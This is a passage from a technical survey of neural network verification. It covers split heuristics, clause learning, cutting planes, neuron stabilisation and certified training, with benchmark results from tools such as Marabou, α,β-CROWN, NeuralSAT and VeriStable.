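FSB tries one split at a time. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries pairs of consecutive splits for the first five levels of the tree, then returns to a faster method. A bad split near the top wastes the most computation, because both halves may have to repeat the same work.

In Marabou, a split that stabilises p other neurons in one half and q in the other scores pq/(p + q + 1). Stabilising five neurons in each half scores 2.3. Stabilising nine in one half and one in the other scores only 0.8, because the second half would remain almost as hard as before.

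In α,β-CROWN, looking ahead reduced the average time by 15% to 24% on robust image questions that needed branching, and solved two more of them than FSB. The results in Marabou varied more. With BaBSR as the basic heuristic and a depth setting of five, the number of solved questions on one benchmark rose from 30 to 47. With a depth of four or six, it rose only to 36, so the larger gain may not carry over to other problems. Looking ahead also adds work at the start, which increased the time for one easy question from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds, although the time for a hard one fell from 538 seconds to 66.

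#### Learning from earlier searches

A verifier that checks the same network many times could learn which splits work well. In 2019, Jingyue Lu and Pawan Kumar trained a graph neural network to choose splits. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a version that also learned during the search needed 269 branches on the easy Base questions, compared with 585 for BaBSR, and took less than half as long.

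Swisa and Katz trained a program to choose splits using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The program first imitates existing heuristics and then tries its own choices. Each split receives a penalty equal to the number of splits that follow in its part of the tree, divided by the largest number possible. Training took about two hours on 5% of the questions.

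Swisa and Katz's trained heuristic solved 147 of 170 questions in Marabou on the ACAS Xu safety properties, compared with 145 for BaBSR and 143 for a heuristic that prefers neurons whose limits are balanced around 0. Its average time was 10% below that of the fastest existing heuristic on these properties and 6% below on robustness questions. It was faster even though the solver ran slightly more iterations on average than with some of the other heuristics. Swisa and Katz tested only these small networks and trained a separate program for each type of question.

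### Skipping subproblems along a branch

Most subproblems in a search tree have inconclusive bounds and only lead to smaller subproblems. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid bounding many of them. Along any branch, bounds usually rise with each split until they become positive, so the verifier can make several splits at once and look for the point where the sign changes.

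The simpler method computes bounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on splits ahead until one is positive, then uses binary search to find the first split where the bound is positive. If a branch needs 20 splits, this takes about ten bounds instead of 20. The other method predicts where the bounds will cross 0 from the rate at which they rise. Afterwards, the verifier still has to check every side branch it passed.

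The table for the three-neuron example showed that bounds do not always rise. Ren and his co-authors examined the trees of α,β-CROWN and found that bounds never fell along 97% to 99% of branches in four networks, and along 72% in a fifth. A drop does not make the result wrong, but it can lead to extra work.

On 500 questions about MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the predictive method reduced average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network, while the simpler one saved about 4%. Some questions took up to 17% longer. The advantage came from long branches, because short ones leave little to skip. Making several splits at once also means choosing all the neurons from one set of scores, without the information each new bound would provide.

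### Searching for a counterexample

A counterexample is a single input with one activation pattern, so a program can confirm it by running the network once. A proof must rule out violations under every pattern that occurs in the ball, although one bound can rule them out for many patterns at once.

If we replace the constant 0.3 in the three-neuron example with −0.2, the smallest margin becomes −0.1. The first linear bound is again lowest at the input (−1, 1). Running the network there gives a margin of −0.1, so this input is a counterexample and the search ends after one bound, whereas the robust version needed two more subproblems.

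Verifiers therefore usually start with a gradient attack. In the experiments of Davis and colleagues, α,β-CROWN first ran an attack, then tried to prove robustness without splitting, and began branch and bound only if both failed. With FSB, it solved 617 of 1,072 image questions, and 411 of these were proofs that needed branching. The attack and the initial bounds solved most of the other 206. SuperSimple, a tool in the 2026 competition, runs a gradient attack and computes bounds with CROWN and then α-CROWN, but never splits.

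#### Linear programs within one region

A gradient attack takes small steps and can stop before it reaches the worst input in a region. A search can instead fix the activation pattern of its current input and solve a linear program to find the exact smallest margin in that region. The solution often lies on the region's border, and the search can continue from there into the next region.

Suppose the search in the non-robust example starts at (0.8, 0.8), where both unstable neurons are active. The first linear program finds a margin of 1 at (0, 1), on the border with the region where neuron 1 is active and the other is not. A second linear program in that region finds the counterexample (−1, 1). Like a gradient attack, this search can get stuck where every neighbouring region has a higher margin, and it then proves nothing about the rest of the ball.

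#### Branch and bound as an attack

Branch and bound can escape such places because it keeps other subproblems open. Each bound that fails to prove the property also provides an input to test. BaBSR runs the network at the solution of each linear program, and the method of Li and colleagues runs it at the corner x*. As the search fixes more neurons, the relaxation becomes more accurate, so its minimum is more likely to be a real violation. In 2022, Huan Zhang and co-authors developed an attack based on branch and bound, and in the experiments on looking ahead, α,β-CROWN ran this attack first.

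The order in which a verifier takes subproblems matters much more for finding a counterexample than for proving robustness. If the network is robust, the verifier must close every branch, and the order does not change the tree as long as each split depends only on its own subproblem. If there is a counterexample, exploring its branch early can avoid nearly all of the search. Bunel's programs always take the subproblem with the lowest bound, where a violation seems most likely.

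Oliva, a verifier from 2025, directs its search more strongly towards violations. Ren and colleagues ran it on their 500 questions with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Oliva found 44 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 7, but Oliva proved robustness in only 284 cases, compared with 364 for α,β-CROWN. Search order alone should not make a proof much longer, so other differences between the two programs probably explain why Oliva proved fewer cases. The tests ran on an eight-core machine, so the times may not reflect how α,β-CROWN performs on the GPUs it was designed for.

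The choice of which neurons to split also affects the search for counterexamples. Swisa and Katz ran Marabou on the same robustness questions with different heuristics. It found 253 counterexamples with the learned heuristic, 244 with BaBSR, and 88 with a heuristic that prefers neurons whose earlier splits had the largest effect.

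## What a partial activation pattern implies

Branch and bound discards a subproblem if the bound on its margin is positive and splits it if the bound is inconclusive. An inconclusive subproblem may still determine the states of further neurons, which then need no split. A discarded subproblem rules out a combination of neuron states, which can save work in other branches and in later questions about the same network. These deductions take computing time, so they help only if they save more time than they use.

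### Neurons that become stable within a branch

In the three-neuron network, making neuron 1 inactive also makes neuron 2 inactive, so one split fixes the states of both. This leaves the network unchanged, unlike methods that train networks to have more stable neurons.

The linear bounds that verifiers compute anyway reveal some of these neurons. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, introduced VeriStable, which spends extra time looking for more. It keeps a list of partial patterns and repeats these steps:

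1. Take up to 4,000 partial patterns from the list and process them in parallel.
2. Fix any neurons whose states follow from combinations that the search has already ruled out.
3. Rank the undecided neurons by how close one of their limits is to 0, and use an optimisation solver to tighten the limits of the first 64.
4. Compute linear bounds on the margin. If they prove it positive, discard the pattern and record the combination.
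5. Otherwise, choose an undecided neuron and add both halves to the list.

Step 3, which VeriStable runs only on some passes, solves mixed-integer programs that include all the splits made so far. It starts with neurons that have a limit near 0, because a small improvement is enough to make them stable. For a neuron with limits of −0.1 and 3, the solver works on the lower limit first and can skip the upper limit if the lower one rises to 0. If the solver fails, VeriStable continues with the limits it already has.

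The paper illustrates this with a network of four hidden neurons. Linear bounds leave all four unstable and give a lower bound of −0.166 on the margin. Tightening raises one neuron's lower limit from −0.16 to 0, so this neuron is always active. The bound on the margin rises to −0.094, which is still inconclusive, but only three neurons remain unstable, so there are at most 8 patterns instead of 16.

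VeriStable also restarts its search if the tree grows too large. It then discards the tree, keeps the combinations it has ruled out, and splits the neurons in a different order.

Duong and colleagues tested these features separately on 51 hard questions about variants of an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. The baseline was NeuralSAT, the verifier that VeriStable extends. Each question had a 900-second limit, and the average times count timeouts as 900 seconds.

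| Version | Questions solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 867 s |
| Stabilisation only | 6 | 833 s |
| Parallel search only | 14 | 713 s |
| Parallel search and restarts | 17 | 741 s |
| Parallel search and stabilisation | 38 | 431 s |
| All three | 48 | 330 s |

The full version of VeriStable solved 12 times as many questions as NeuralSAT, but no single feature explains this gain. Stabilisation added only two questions on its own, but 24 when combined with parallel search. The paper explains that stable neurons make the tree narrower, so processing 4,000 patterns at a time covers more of it. The ratio also depends on a small baseline, since NeuralSAT solved only four questions. On four standard benchmarks from the 2022 competition, VeriStable proved 392 properties and NeuralSAT proved 367.

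α,β-CROWN solved 40 of the 51 hard questions. This comparison disadvantages α,β-CROWN because the researchers had removed every question that it or MN-BaB, another branch-and-bound verifier, could solve within 200 seconds.

Stabilisation took a considerable share of the running time and usually made few neurons stable per call. It worked best early in the search. It also matters most there, because a neuron that becomes stable near a leaf saves very little search.

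### Dependencies between pairs of neurons

In *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (2020), Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues look for pairs of unstable neurons in which a particular state of one forces a particular state of the other. With n unstable neurons, each such dependency rules out 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ nominal patterns, or a quarter of them. Two dependencies may rule out some of the same patterns, so together they may rule out less than half.

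For two neurons in the same layer, the test computes the range of each pre-activation over the points where the other is 0. In the three-neuron example, neuron 2 has pre-activation −1 wherever neuron 1 has pre-activation 0, and neuron 1 has pre-activation 1 wherever neuron 2 has pre-activation 0, so if neuron 1 is inactive, neuron 2 is inactive. In the first layer, two neurons whose borders both cross the ball but do not meet inside it are always dependent, because the borders cut the ball into three pieces instead of four.

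For neurons in consecutive layers, the test checks how an inactive neuron in the earlier layer affects one in the later layer. Suppose a second-layer neuron's pre-activation is at most 1.5, and one first-layer neuron contributes up to 2 to it. If the first-layer neuron is inactive, it contributes nothing and the upper limit falls to −0.5, so the second-layer neuron is inactive too.

Their verifier, Venus, gives the dependencies to a mixed-integer solver as inequalities. With a₁ and a₂ as the variables that are 1 for active neurons and 0 for inactive ones, the dependency in the example becomes a₂ ≤ a₁. Venus repeats the analysis during the search, because fixing some neurons creates new dependencies among the others. If a dependency holds only where neuron k is active, the inequality is

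a₂ ≤ a₁ + (1 − aₖ).

In branches where neuron k is inactive, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the inequality has no effect.

Botoeva and colleagues measured the benefit of dependencies on 100 images, using an MNIST network with two layers of 512 neurons and a radius of 0.05. On the images that every version solved, dependencies reduced the average time from 38 to 26 seconds. They did not increase the number of images solved within an hour each, which stayed at 98. The tighter encoding of Anderson and colleagues solved all 100 but took 36 seconds on average.

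Running the analysis too often cancels out the gain. The solver lets Venus add inequalities at many points during a search, and average times were best when Venus used only about one in every 4,000 to 7,000 of these points. On ACAS Xu, the researchers switched the analysis off and relied on splitting the inputs. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), a later version of Venus also used dependencies to divide a problem into subproblems with fewer undecided neurons.

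### Clauses learned from refuted patterns

SAT solvers record each failed combination as a clause, a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. In the three-neuron example, no input makes neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active, so the clause is "neuron 1 is active or neuron 2 is inactive". If a later branch makes neuron 1 inactive, the solver can use this clause to fix neuron 2 as inactive without computing any bounds. It can also fix neuron 1 as active when a branch makes neuron 2 active.

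Suppose the verifier had already split ten other neurons before it found this contradiction. A clause that forbids this combination of 12 states would be correct, but it would not help elsewhere in the same tree. Every other branch has the opposite state for at least one of the 12 neurons, so it already satisfies the clause. To learn a clause that helps in other branches, the verifier has to find out which states caused the contradiction.

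An infeasible linear program provides this information. Here the inequalities x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 imply 0 ≥ 1, so the ten other splits are irrelevant and the clause needs only two states. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) describes PICID, a method in Marabou that uses such contradictions to keep its clauses short.

Most clauses have a weaker meaning, because verifiers also discard patterns that do occur but have a positive margin. In the example, the margin is at least 0.4 when neuron 1 is inactive, so the verifier adds the clause "neuron 1 is active". Neuron 1 is inactive on half the box, so the clause means only that any counterexample must have neuron 1 active. Such a clause applies only to this margin, whereas a dependency holds for every margin on the same box.

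#### NeuralSAT

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, combined clause learning with linear bounds in NeuralSAT. A SAT solver chooses the neurons' states, and a second program checks them against the network:

1. Choose a state for an undecided neuron.
2. Apply the clauses until they fix no further neurons.
3. Use a linear program and linear bounds to check whether a counterexample could still have this partial pattern.
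4. If it could, fix every neuron that the new bounds show to be stable, and go back to step 1.
5. If it could not, trace the conflict back to its causes, store a new clause, and undo the choices that led to it.

Step 4 is cheap because the verifier needs the bounds anyway. On average, it added 4% to the running time.

Step 5 can skip several levels of the tree at once. Suppose the solver already has four clauses about neurons A to E:

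- If A is active, B is active.
- If B is active, D is active.
- If A is active and E is inactive, C is active.
- C and D are not both active.

The solver makes E inactive in its third choice and A active in its sixth. The clauses then force B, D and C to be active, which contradicts the last clause. Tracing the contradiction back shows that A can't be active while E is inactive, whatever the solver chose in between. The solver stores the clause "A is inactive or E is active", returns to its third choice, and fixes A as inactive there. Ordinary branch and bound would have undone only the sixth choice and might have repeated the same mistake after a different fourth or fifth choice.

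The evidence that clauses speed up verification is less direct than Duong and colleagues suggest. On 60 hard CIFAR-10 questions, NeuralSAT solved 38 without restarts and 58 with up to three restarts. But both versions used clause learning, so this experiment measures the effect of restarts. Duong and colleagues argue that restarts would help little without clauses, because each new search would only try a different order, but they did not test restarts without clauses. The median number of choices fell by 9%, which is consistent with clauses shortening the later searches.

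They also point out that clauses on their largest network, which has 62,464 neurons, had an average length of 16, and that a clause of that length excludes 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ nominal patterns, or one in every 65,536. Many of these patterns would never have occurred or would have been easy to discard with bounds, so the count is a poor measure of the time saved.

NeuralSAT later added stabilisation. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), it came second in the 2025 verification competition.

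### Clauses and cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every true solution satisfies but some solutions of the relaxation violate. Any clause can become a linear inequality in the variables a. If a refuted pattern has p active neurons, the inequality is

(sum of a over the active neurons) − (sum of a over the inactive neurons) ≤ p − 1.

For neuron 1 inactive and neuron 2 active, this gives a₂ − a₁ ≤ 0, the same inequality as the dependency.

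In the three-neuron example, this inequality does not improve the first bound. The relaxation reaches its minimum of −0.1 at the input (−1, 1), where a₂ = ½ and a₁ can also be ½, which satisfies the inequality. The inequality helps after a split on neuron 1. In the inactive half, a₁ is 0, so a₂ must also be 0. The bound for this half then rises from −0.1 to 0.4, even if the verifier still uses neuron 2's old limits.

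The inequality h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0 between the neurons' outputs helps more, raising the first bound to 0.4 without any splits. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which uses such inequalities in backward propagation. It accepts linear inequalities that combine pre-activations, outputs and the variables a from any layers. Like β-CROWN, it gives each inequality a multiplier, so it needs no linear programming solver to compute the bounds.

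GCP-CROWN gets its inequalities from a mixed-integer solver with branching switched off. The solver runs on CPUs while a GPU handles the splits. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, in less than 5 seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it proved twice as many properties as the best tool in the 2021 competition.

On large networks, the mixed-integer solver may run out of time before finding any cutting planes. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces BICCOS, a method that derives cutting planes from the search tree. BICCOS turns each refuted pattern into an inequality of the type shown above and applies it to all open subproblems.

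Long patterns give weak inequalities. For ten active neurons, the inequality requires the ten variables to add up to at most 9, but a relaxation that sets them all to ½ already satisfies it with a sum of 5. BICCOS therefore scores how much each neuron contributed to the refutation, drops some low-scoring ones, and checks whether the bound is still positive. Before the main search, it also grows several shallow trees with different splits to collect short patterns. Zhou and colleagues report that BICCOS finds hundreds of useful inequalities per search and works on image classifiers that are too large for GCP-CROWN's mixed-integer solver.

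### Using clauses again in related questions

Finding the largest radius at which a network is robust around an image takes a series of queries about the same network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses the clauses from earlier queries in later ones. A clause remains valid if the new query allows only inputs and violations that the old one also allowed, because any counterexample to the new query is then also a counterexample to the old one.

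Clauses learned for a larger ball therefore remain valid for smaller ones. Suppose the search finds a violation at radius 0.1, proves robustness at 0.05 and next tries 0.075. It can reuse the clauses from 0.1, but not those from 0.05, because the ball of radius 0.075 may contain a counterexample with a pattern that was ruled out at 0.05. Similarly, when the input box is split, its clauses remain valid for each part because each part lies inside the original box.

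Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou and tested it on three tasks:

| Task | Without reuse | With reuse | Clauses stored | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust radius, MNIST | 315.6 s | 233.5 s | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Input splits, spacecraft docking | 84.1 s | 43.9 s | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Smallest explanation, traffic signs | 848.5 features | 844.2 features | 92.1 | 2.3 |

The last two columns are averages per task. Reuse made the first task 1.35 times faster and the second 1.92 times faster. It also raised the number of MNIST images with a known radius from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. In the third task, the verifier looks for a small set of pixel values that fixes the network's answer whatever the other pixels are. Reuse barely changed the size of these sets, and only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses that could carry over.

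The verifier used inherited clauses far less often than it stored new ones. In the first task, it used an inherited clause about once for every 13 clauses it stored. Inheriting clauses can still be worthwhile, because checking them takes much less time than computing a bound, and a single use near the top of the tree can remove a large branch.

### Testing every neuron before the search

Clause learning has to wait until a branch fails. Davis and Wu derive similar facts beforehand by fixing each unstable neuron first as active and then as inactive, with a quick round of bounds each time. There are three possible results:

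- If one state is impossible, the neuron is stable.
- If a state makes another neuron stable, the verifier records an implication between the two.
- If neither happens, the bounds can still be useful. The true range of any other neuron must lie within the two ranges from the active and inactive cases combined.

The earlier second-layer neuron with pre-activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5 illustrates the last point. If neuron 1 is inactive, this pre-activation is 0.5. If neuron 1 is active, linear bounds that use x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 give [0.5, 1.5]. Together, the two cases give [0.5, 1.5], the true range, whereas interval bounds gave [−0.5, 2.5].

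During the search, a SAT solver checks each partial pattern against the recorded implications and shortens new clauses. If a clause comes from a pattern in which neurons 1 and 2 are both inactive, the verifier can drop neuron 2, because neuron 1's state implies neuron 2's. If logic alone cannot shorten a clause, the verifier fixes the states one at a time, starting with those that tightened the bounds most, and stops when the bounds refute the pattern.

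The table shows the number of properties proved with and without these lemmas. Marabou already used PICID and α,β-CROWN already used BICCOS, so the gains are in addition to those from ordinary clause learning. The SafeNLP networks classify text, and the TinyImageNet networks classify images.

| Verifier and benchmark | Without lemmas | With lemmas | Share of time for testing neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
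| Marabou, ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 2.6% |
| Marabou, MNIST | 102 | 137 | 19.2% |
| Marabou, SafeNLP | 242 | 266 | under 0.1% |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 | 0.2% |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 | 0.4% |
| α,β-CROWN, CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 | 2.0% |
| α,β-CROWN, TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 | 6.0% |

The gains were much larger in Marabou, perhaps because each of its subproblems takes longer. On CNN-B-Adv, the lemmas reduced the average number of subproblems in α,β-CROWN from 9,096 to 2,652, but the average proof time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. A GPU bounds many subproblems at once, so avoiding most of them may save little time.

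The SAT check refuted only about 1% of the subproblems it examined in Marabou and 2% to 7% in α,β-CROWN, but Marabou shortened over 90% of the clauses it tried to shorten. The lemmas did not help find counterexamples on SafeNLP, where Marabou found 575 with them and 596 without. Davis and Wu attribute this to the lemmas changing the search order, which can delay reaching a branch with a counterexample.

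### Patterns as certified regions

When a verifier discards a subproblem because its margin is positive, it has proved that all inputs in the ball with that subproblem's partial pattern get the same class. One can also prove such a statement for every input with the pattern, including those outside the ball. Divya Gopinath and co-authors proposed this in 2019, and Chuqin Geng and co-authors later used patterns typical of a class as specifications for verifiers.

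With the constant −0.2 instead of 0.3, the three-neuron network is not robust on the box, because the margin at (−1, 1) is −0.1. But when neuron 2 is active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, so neuron 1 is active too and the first two terms of the margin add up to 1. The margin is then at least 0.8, however large the inputs are. Fixing this one neuron as active therefore certifies the entire half-plane x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, including points such as (100, −50) that no reasonable ball around a known input would contain.

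A robustness ball can include inputs that don't have the pattern. The network is robust within a radius of 2 around (2, 2), but this ball contains the origin, where neuron 2 is inactive, so the pattern guarantees nothing there. The pattern also doesn't guarantee robustness at every input that has it, because a small change can switch neuron 2 off. At (2, 2), the border where neuron 2 switches off is 1.5 away, so the pattern certifies a radius of 1.5, although the true robust radius is 2.5.

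Checking whether a new input belongs to the region is easy, since one run of the network shows its neurons' states. Finding a useful pattern is harder. One method starts from the full pattern of a known input and drops neurons as long as the proof still succeeds, much as verifiers shorten clauses. Another fixes only the neurons that have the same state for nearly all training examples of a class. Few new inputs will match a pattern that fixes too many neurons, but if it fixes too few, the region may contain inputs that the network assigns to another class, and then no proof exists.

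A proof for a partial pattern can also take longer than a proof for a ball. Without a ball, the inputs may vary over their whole range, so many of the neurons that the pattern does not fix will be unstable. A verifier can require both the pattern and a ball, possibly a larger ball than it could certify without the pattern, but the result then covers only inputs that meet both conditions.

A successful proof shows only that the network gives the same class to every input matching the partial pattern. Some of these inputs may be photographs of something else, or may not resemble any real image. Because the pattern is taken from the network's neurons, it cannot be used to distinguish them from correctly classified inputs.

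## Experiments that change how many neurons are stable

Researchers can change a network so that more or fewer of its neurons are stable, rather than looking for stable neurons during the search, and then compare verification times. Training for stability also changes the weights and the margins. Duong and colleagues point out that the proof then applies to the changed network, not the original.

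### A loss that rewards stability

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a term to the training loss that is low when a neuron's limits have the same sign. For limits L and U on the pre-activation, the term is

−tanh(1 + LU).

If the neuron is stable, LU is at least 0 and the term lies between −1 and −0.76. If the neuron is unstable, LU is negative and the term approaches 1 as LU falls. The product of the signs of L and U would express the goal more directly, but it is constant except where a limit crosses 0, so it gives training no useful gradient. The full loss is the ordinary loss plus a small weight times the sum of the terms for all neurons.

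Neuron 2 of the three-neuron example has limits of −3 and 1, so its term is −tanh(−2), or 0.96. The term is three times as sensitive to the upper limit as to the lower one. Training therefore mainly lowers the upper limit, which pushes the neuron towards being inactive, its nearer stable state. This push is very weak for neurons with wide ranges. It is about 50 times weaker for limits of −2 and 2 than for limits of −1 and 1.

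Training needs these limits at every step, so Xiao and his co-authors compute them with interval arithmetic. To tighten the limits, they merge the weights of stable active neurons with those of the next layer. For example, if an input x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons that compute x + 2 and −x + 2 are always active and their sum is always 4. Ordinary interval arithmetic gives a range of 3 to 5 for the sum, while merging the weights cancels x and gives exactly 4. In the third layer of one MNIST network, the exact verifier found 32 unstable neurons on average, ordinary interval arithmetic gave 70, and the improved version gave 43. The loss therefore acts on every truly unstable neuron, but also on some that are already stable.

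### Sparse weights and stable neurons

Xiao and colleagues used a network with two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 neurons, and MIPVerify as the exact verifier. They added changes one at a time. The table shows the results for MNIST at ε = 0.1.

| Training | Unstable neurons | Solving time | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 1,518 | 2,970 s | 99.17% | 19.00% |
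| + penalty on the size of weights | 505 | 22.0 s | 99.00% | 82.17% |
| + small weights set to 0 | 503 | 11.7 s | 98.99% | 89.13% |
| + neurons that rarely switch made linear | 278 | 6.4 s | 98.94% | 91.58% |
| + stability loss | 101 | 0.5 s | 98.68% | 94.33% |

The time in the first row is not directly comparable with the rest, because that row covers 100 images with a limit of an hour each, while the others cover 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes.

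Setting small weights to 0 nearly halved the solving time but left the number of unstable neurons almost unchanged. Sparse weights therefore speed up solving by themselves, because they leave fewer variables in the linear programs. The penalty on weights made the network sparser and also reduced the number of unstable neurons by two thirds, so either change could explain its effect on solving time.

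The stability loss cut the solving time by a factor of 13 and reduced the time to build the mixed-integer program from 9.6 to 5.0 seconds per image. Verification, which includes both steps, became about three times as fast.

Xiao and colleagues also trained six networks that differed only in the weight on the stability loss. Networks trained with a higher weight had fewer unstable neurons and were faster to verify. Compared with training without the loss, the highest weight left 16% as many unstable neurons and let verification problems be solved 65 times as fast, but test accuracy was one percentage point lower. This trend across six networks is better evidence for a causal link than a comparison between two.

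The next table gives the results for the other settings, without and with the stability loss.

| Setting | Unstable neurons | Solving time | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.2 | 198 → 108 | 9.4 → 1.1 s | 98.40 → 98.10% | 86.45 → 89.79% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 161 → 102 | 11.8 → 2.8 s | 97.75 → 97.33% | 77.99 → 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 360 → 234 | 21.8 → 13.5 s | 64.64 → 61.12% | 45.53 → 45.93% |
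| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 666 → 54 | 82.9 → 22.3 s | 50.69 → 40.45% | 7.09 → 20.27% |

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy nearly tripled because the verifier timed out less often. Attacks and counterexamples show that the true robust accuracy was between 7.1% and 31.3% without the loss and between 20.3% and 22.7% with it, so the network with more stable neurons may well be the less robust one.

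The number of unstable neurons also predicts solving time poorly when the networks were trained for different tasks. Without the stability loss, the MNIST networks trained for larger perturbation radii had fewer unstable neurons but took longer. With the loss, the CIFAR-10 network trained for radius 8/255 had 54 unstable neurons and took 22 seconds, while the MNIST network trained for radius 0.1 had 101 and took half a second. Xiao and colleagues note that some verification problems took a long time despite having few binary variables, and that nobody had yet identified the other properties that affect solving time.

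Even within a single setting, the 13-fold speed-up may not be due to stability alone, because the loss also narrows the ranges of neurons that stay unstable and changes the margins.

### Eighteen ways to raise stability

Xu, Mozumder and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Verification*, compared the stability loss with two other methods:

- Bias shaping picks unstable neurons with a limit close to 0 and changes their biases. A neuron with limits of −0.2 and 2.2 becomes stable active if its bias rises by 0.2.
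- Stable pruning deletes the unstable neurons whose upper limits are closest to 0. Training then continues, so the remaining neurons can compensate.

They combined each method with six ways of estimating which neurons are unstable, two that use sample inputs and four that compute bounds. They tested the 18 combinations on MNIST networks with two and six layers of 256 neurons and on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, using three verifiers: α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and nnenum.

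The stability loss raised the share of stable neurons by 26 percentage points in the two-layer network and by 55 in the six-layer network, without lowering test accuracy. Most neurons in the convolutional network were stable to begin with, so no method increased their share much. With accuracy unchanged, the verifiers solved up to 5.9 times as many problems as before. MN-BaB had already solved all 50 problems for the two-layer network, but it now solved them 14 times as fast. Lowering accuracy by about one percentage point increased that speedup to more than 30 times.

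The stability loss worked best with sample inputs or simple interval methods. More precise bounds during training did not give better results. Training with optimised linear bounds took more than five times as long and was impractical for the convolutional network.

The choice of problems may have favoured the stabilised networks. Xu and colleagues found that 89% of the problems in the 2022 verification competition could be solved within 30 seconds. To get harder ones, they picked radii at which about half the balls were robust. If stabilising a network also makes it clearly more or less robust, its balls are no longer split about evenly at these radii, which by itself makes the problems easier.

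*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2025) presents a training method that encourages each neuron to keep the same state across inputs within a neighbourhood. This reduces the number of unstable neurons and tightens their bounds.

### Pruning, grafting and the need for non-linearity

In *Linearity Grafting*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replace some neurons' ReLUs with linear functions. They argue that deleting a neuron, the special case in which that function is always 0, may restrict the network too much.

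In the three-neuron example, neuron 2 has a pre-activation z that ranges from −3 to 1. We can remove this neuron from the search either by deleting it or by replacing its ReLU with the line 0.25z + 0.375. Deleting the neuron changes its output by up to 1, while using the line changes the output by at most 0.375.

Chen and colleagues report that grafting improved certifiable robustness on CIFAR-10 by over 30% without certified training. It also made exact verification possible for adversarially trained networks with 17 million parameters.

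Xu and colleagues object that linear neurons take computing time but cannot represent complex data, and that networks containing them need special handling to run and verify. The objection about complex data also applies to pruning, since a deleted neuron represents nothing, though it takes no computing time. The special handling is a practical drawback because software must support layers that mix ReLUs with linear neurons.

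Researchers disagree about how much non-linearity a network needs. Xiao and colleagues suggest that most networks have more neurons than they need, so many can become stable without much loss of accuracy. Their MNIST results support this, since accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. On CIFAR-10, however, it fell by 3.5 points at 2/255 and by 10 points at 8/255, and they concede that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable neurons.

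A network can remain nonlinear even when its neurons are stable on small balls. A neuron can be active throughout the ball around one image and inactive throughout the ball around another, which helps the network tell the two apart. Pruning and grafting remove that ability because they fix the neuron's behaviour for all inputs. Larger balls leave less room between images for neurons to switch, which may be why the stability loss lowered accuracy most at 8/255.

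### Certified training

Certified training aims at provable robustness, and it makes networks easier to verify as a by-product. The usual loss for an input with margins m₁, m₂, … is

log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …).

Adversarial training computes this loss at the worst input an attack finds, which gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball. Interval-based training computes an upper bound by replacing each margin with its interval lower bound. In the three-neuron example, the true minimum margin of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.51, while the interval bound of −0.6 gives 1.04. Training can reduce the interval-based loss only by tightening the intervals or raising the margin, and tighter intervals leave fewer neurons unstable.

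Recent methods combine the two losses. MTL-IBP takes their weighted average, while SABR computes intervals on a small box around the input that the attack finds. In the example, the worst input is (−1, 1), and a box of radius 0.2 around (−0.8, 0.8) contains it. Neuron 2 is inactive throughout this box, and intervals give the exact minimum of 0.4. The small box does not cover the whole ball, so SABR's loss does not prove the network robust, and a verifier has to check the trained network.

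*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduced AD-CERT, which trains a network to reproduce the class probabilities of an adversarially trained "teacher" while also minimising the interval loss. An earlier method, CC-DIST, transfers the teacher's internal features instead. The table compares the two methods on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Test accuracy, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Test accuracy, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
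|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-DIST | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |

SortNet, which does not use ReLUs, reaches a certified accuracy of 40.4% at 8/255.

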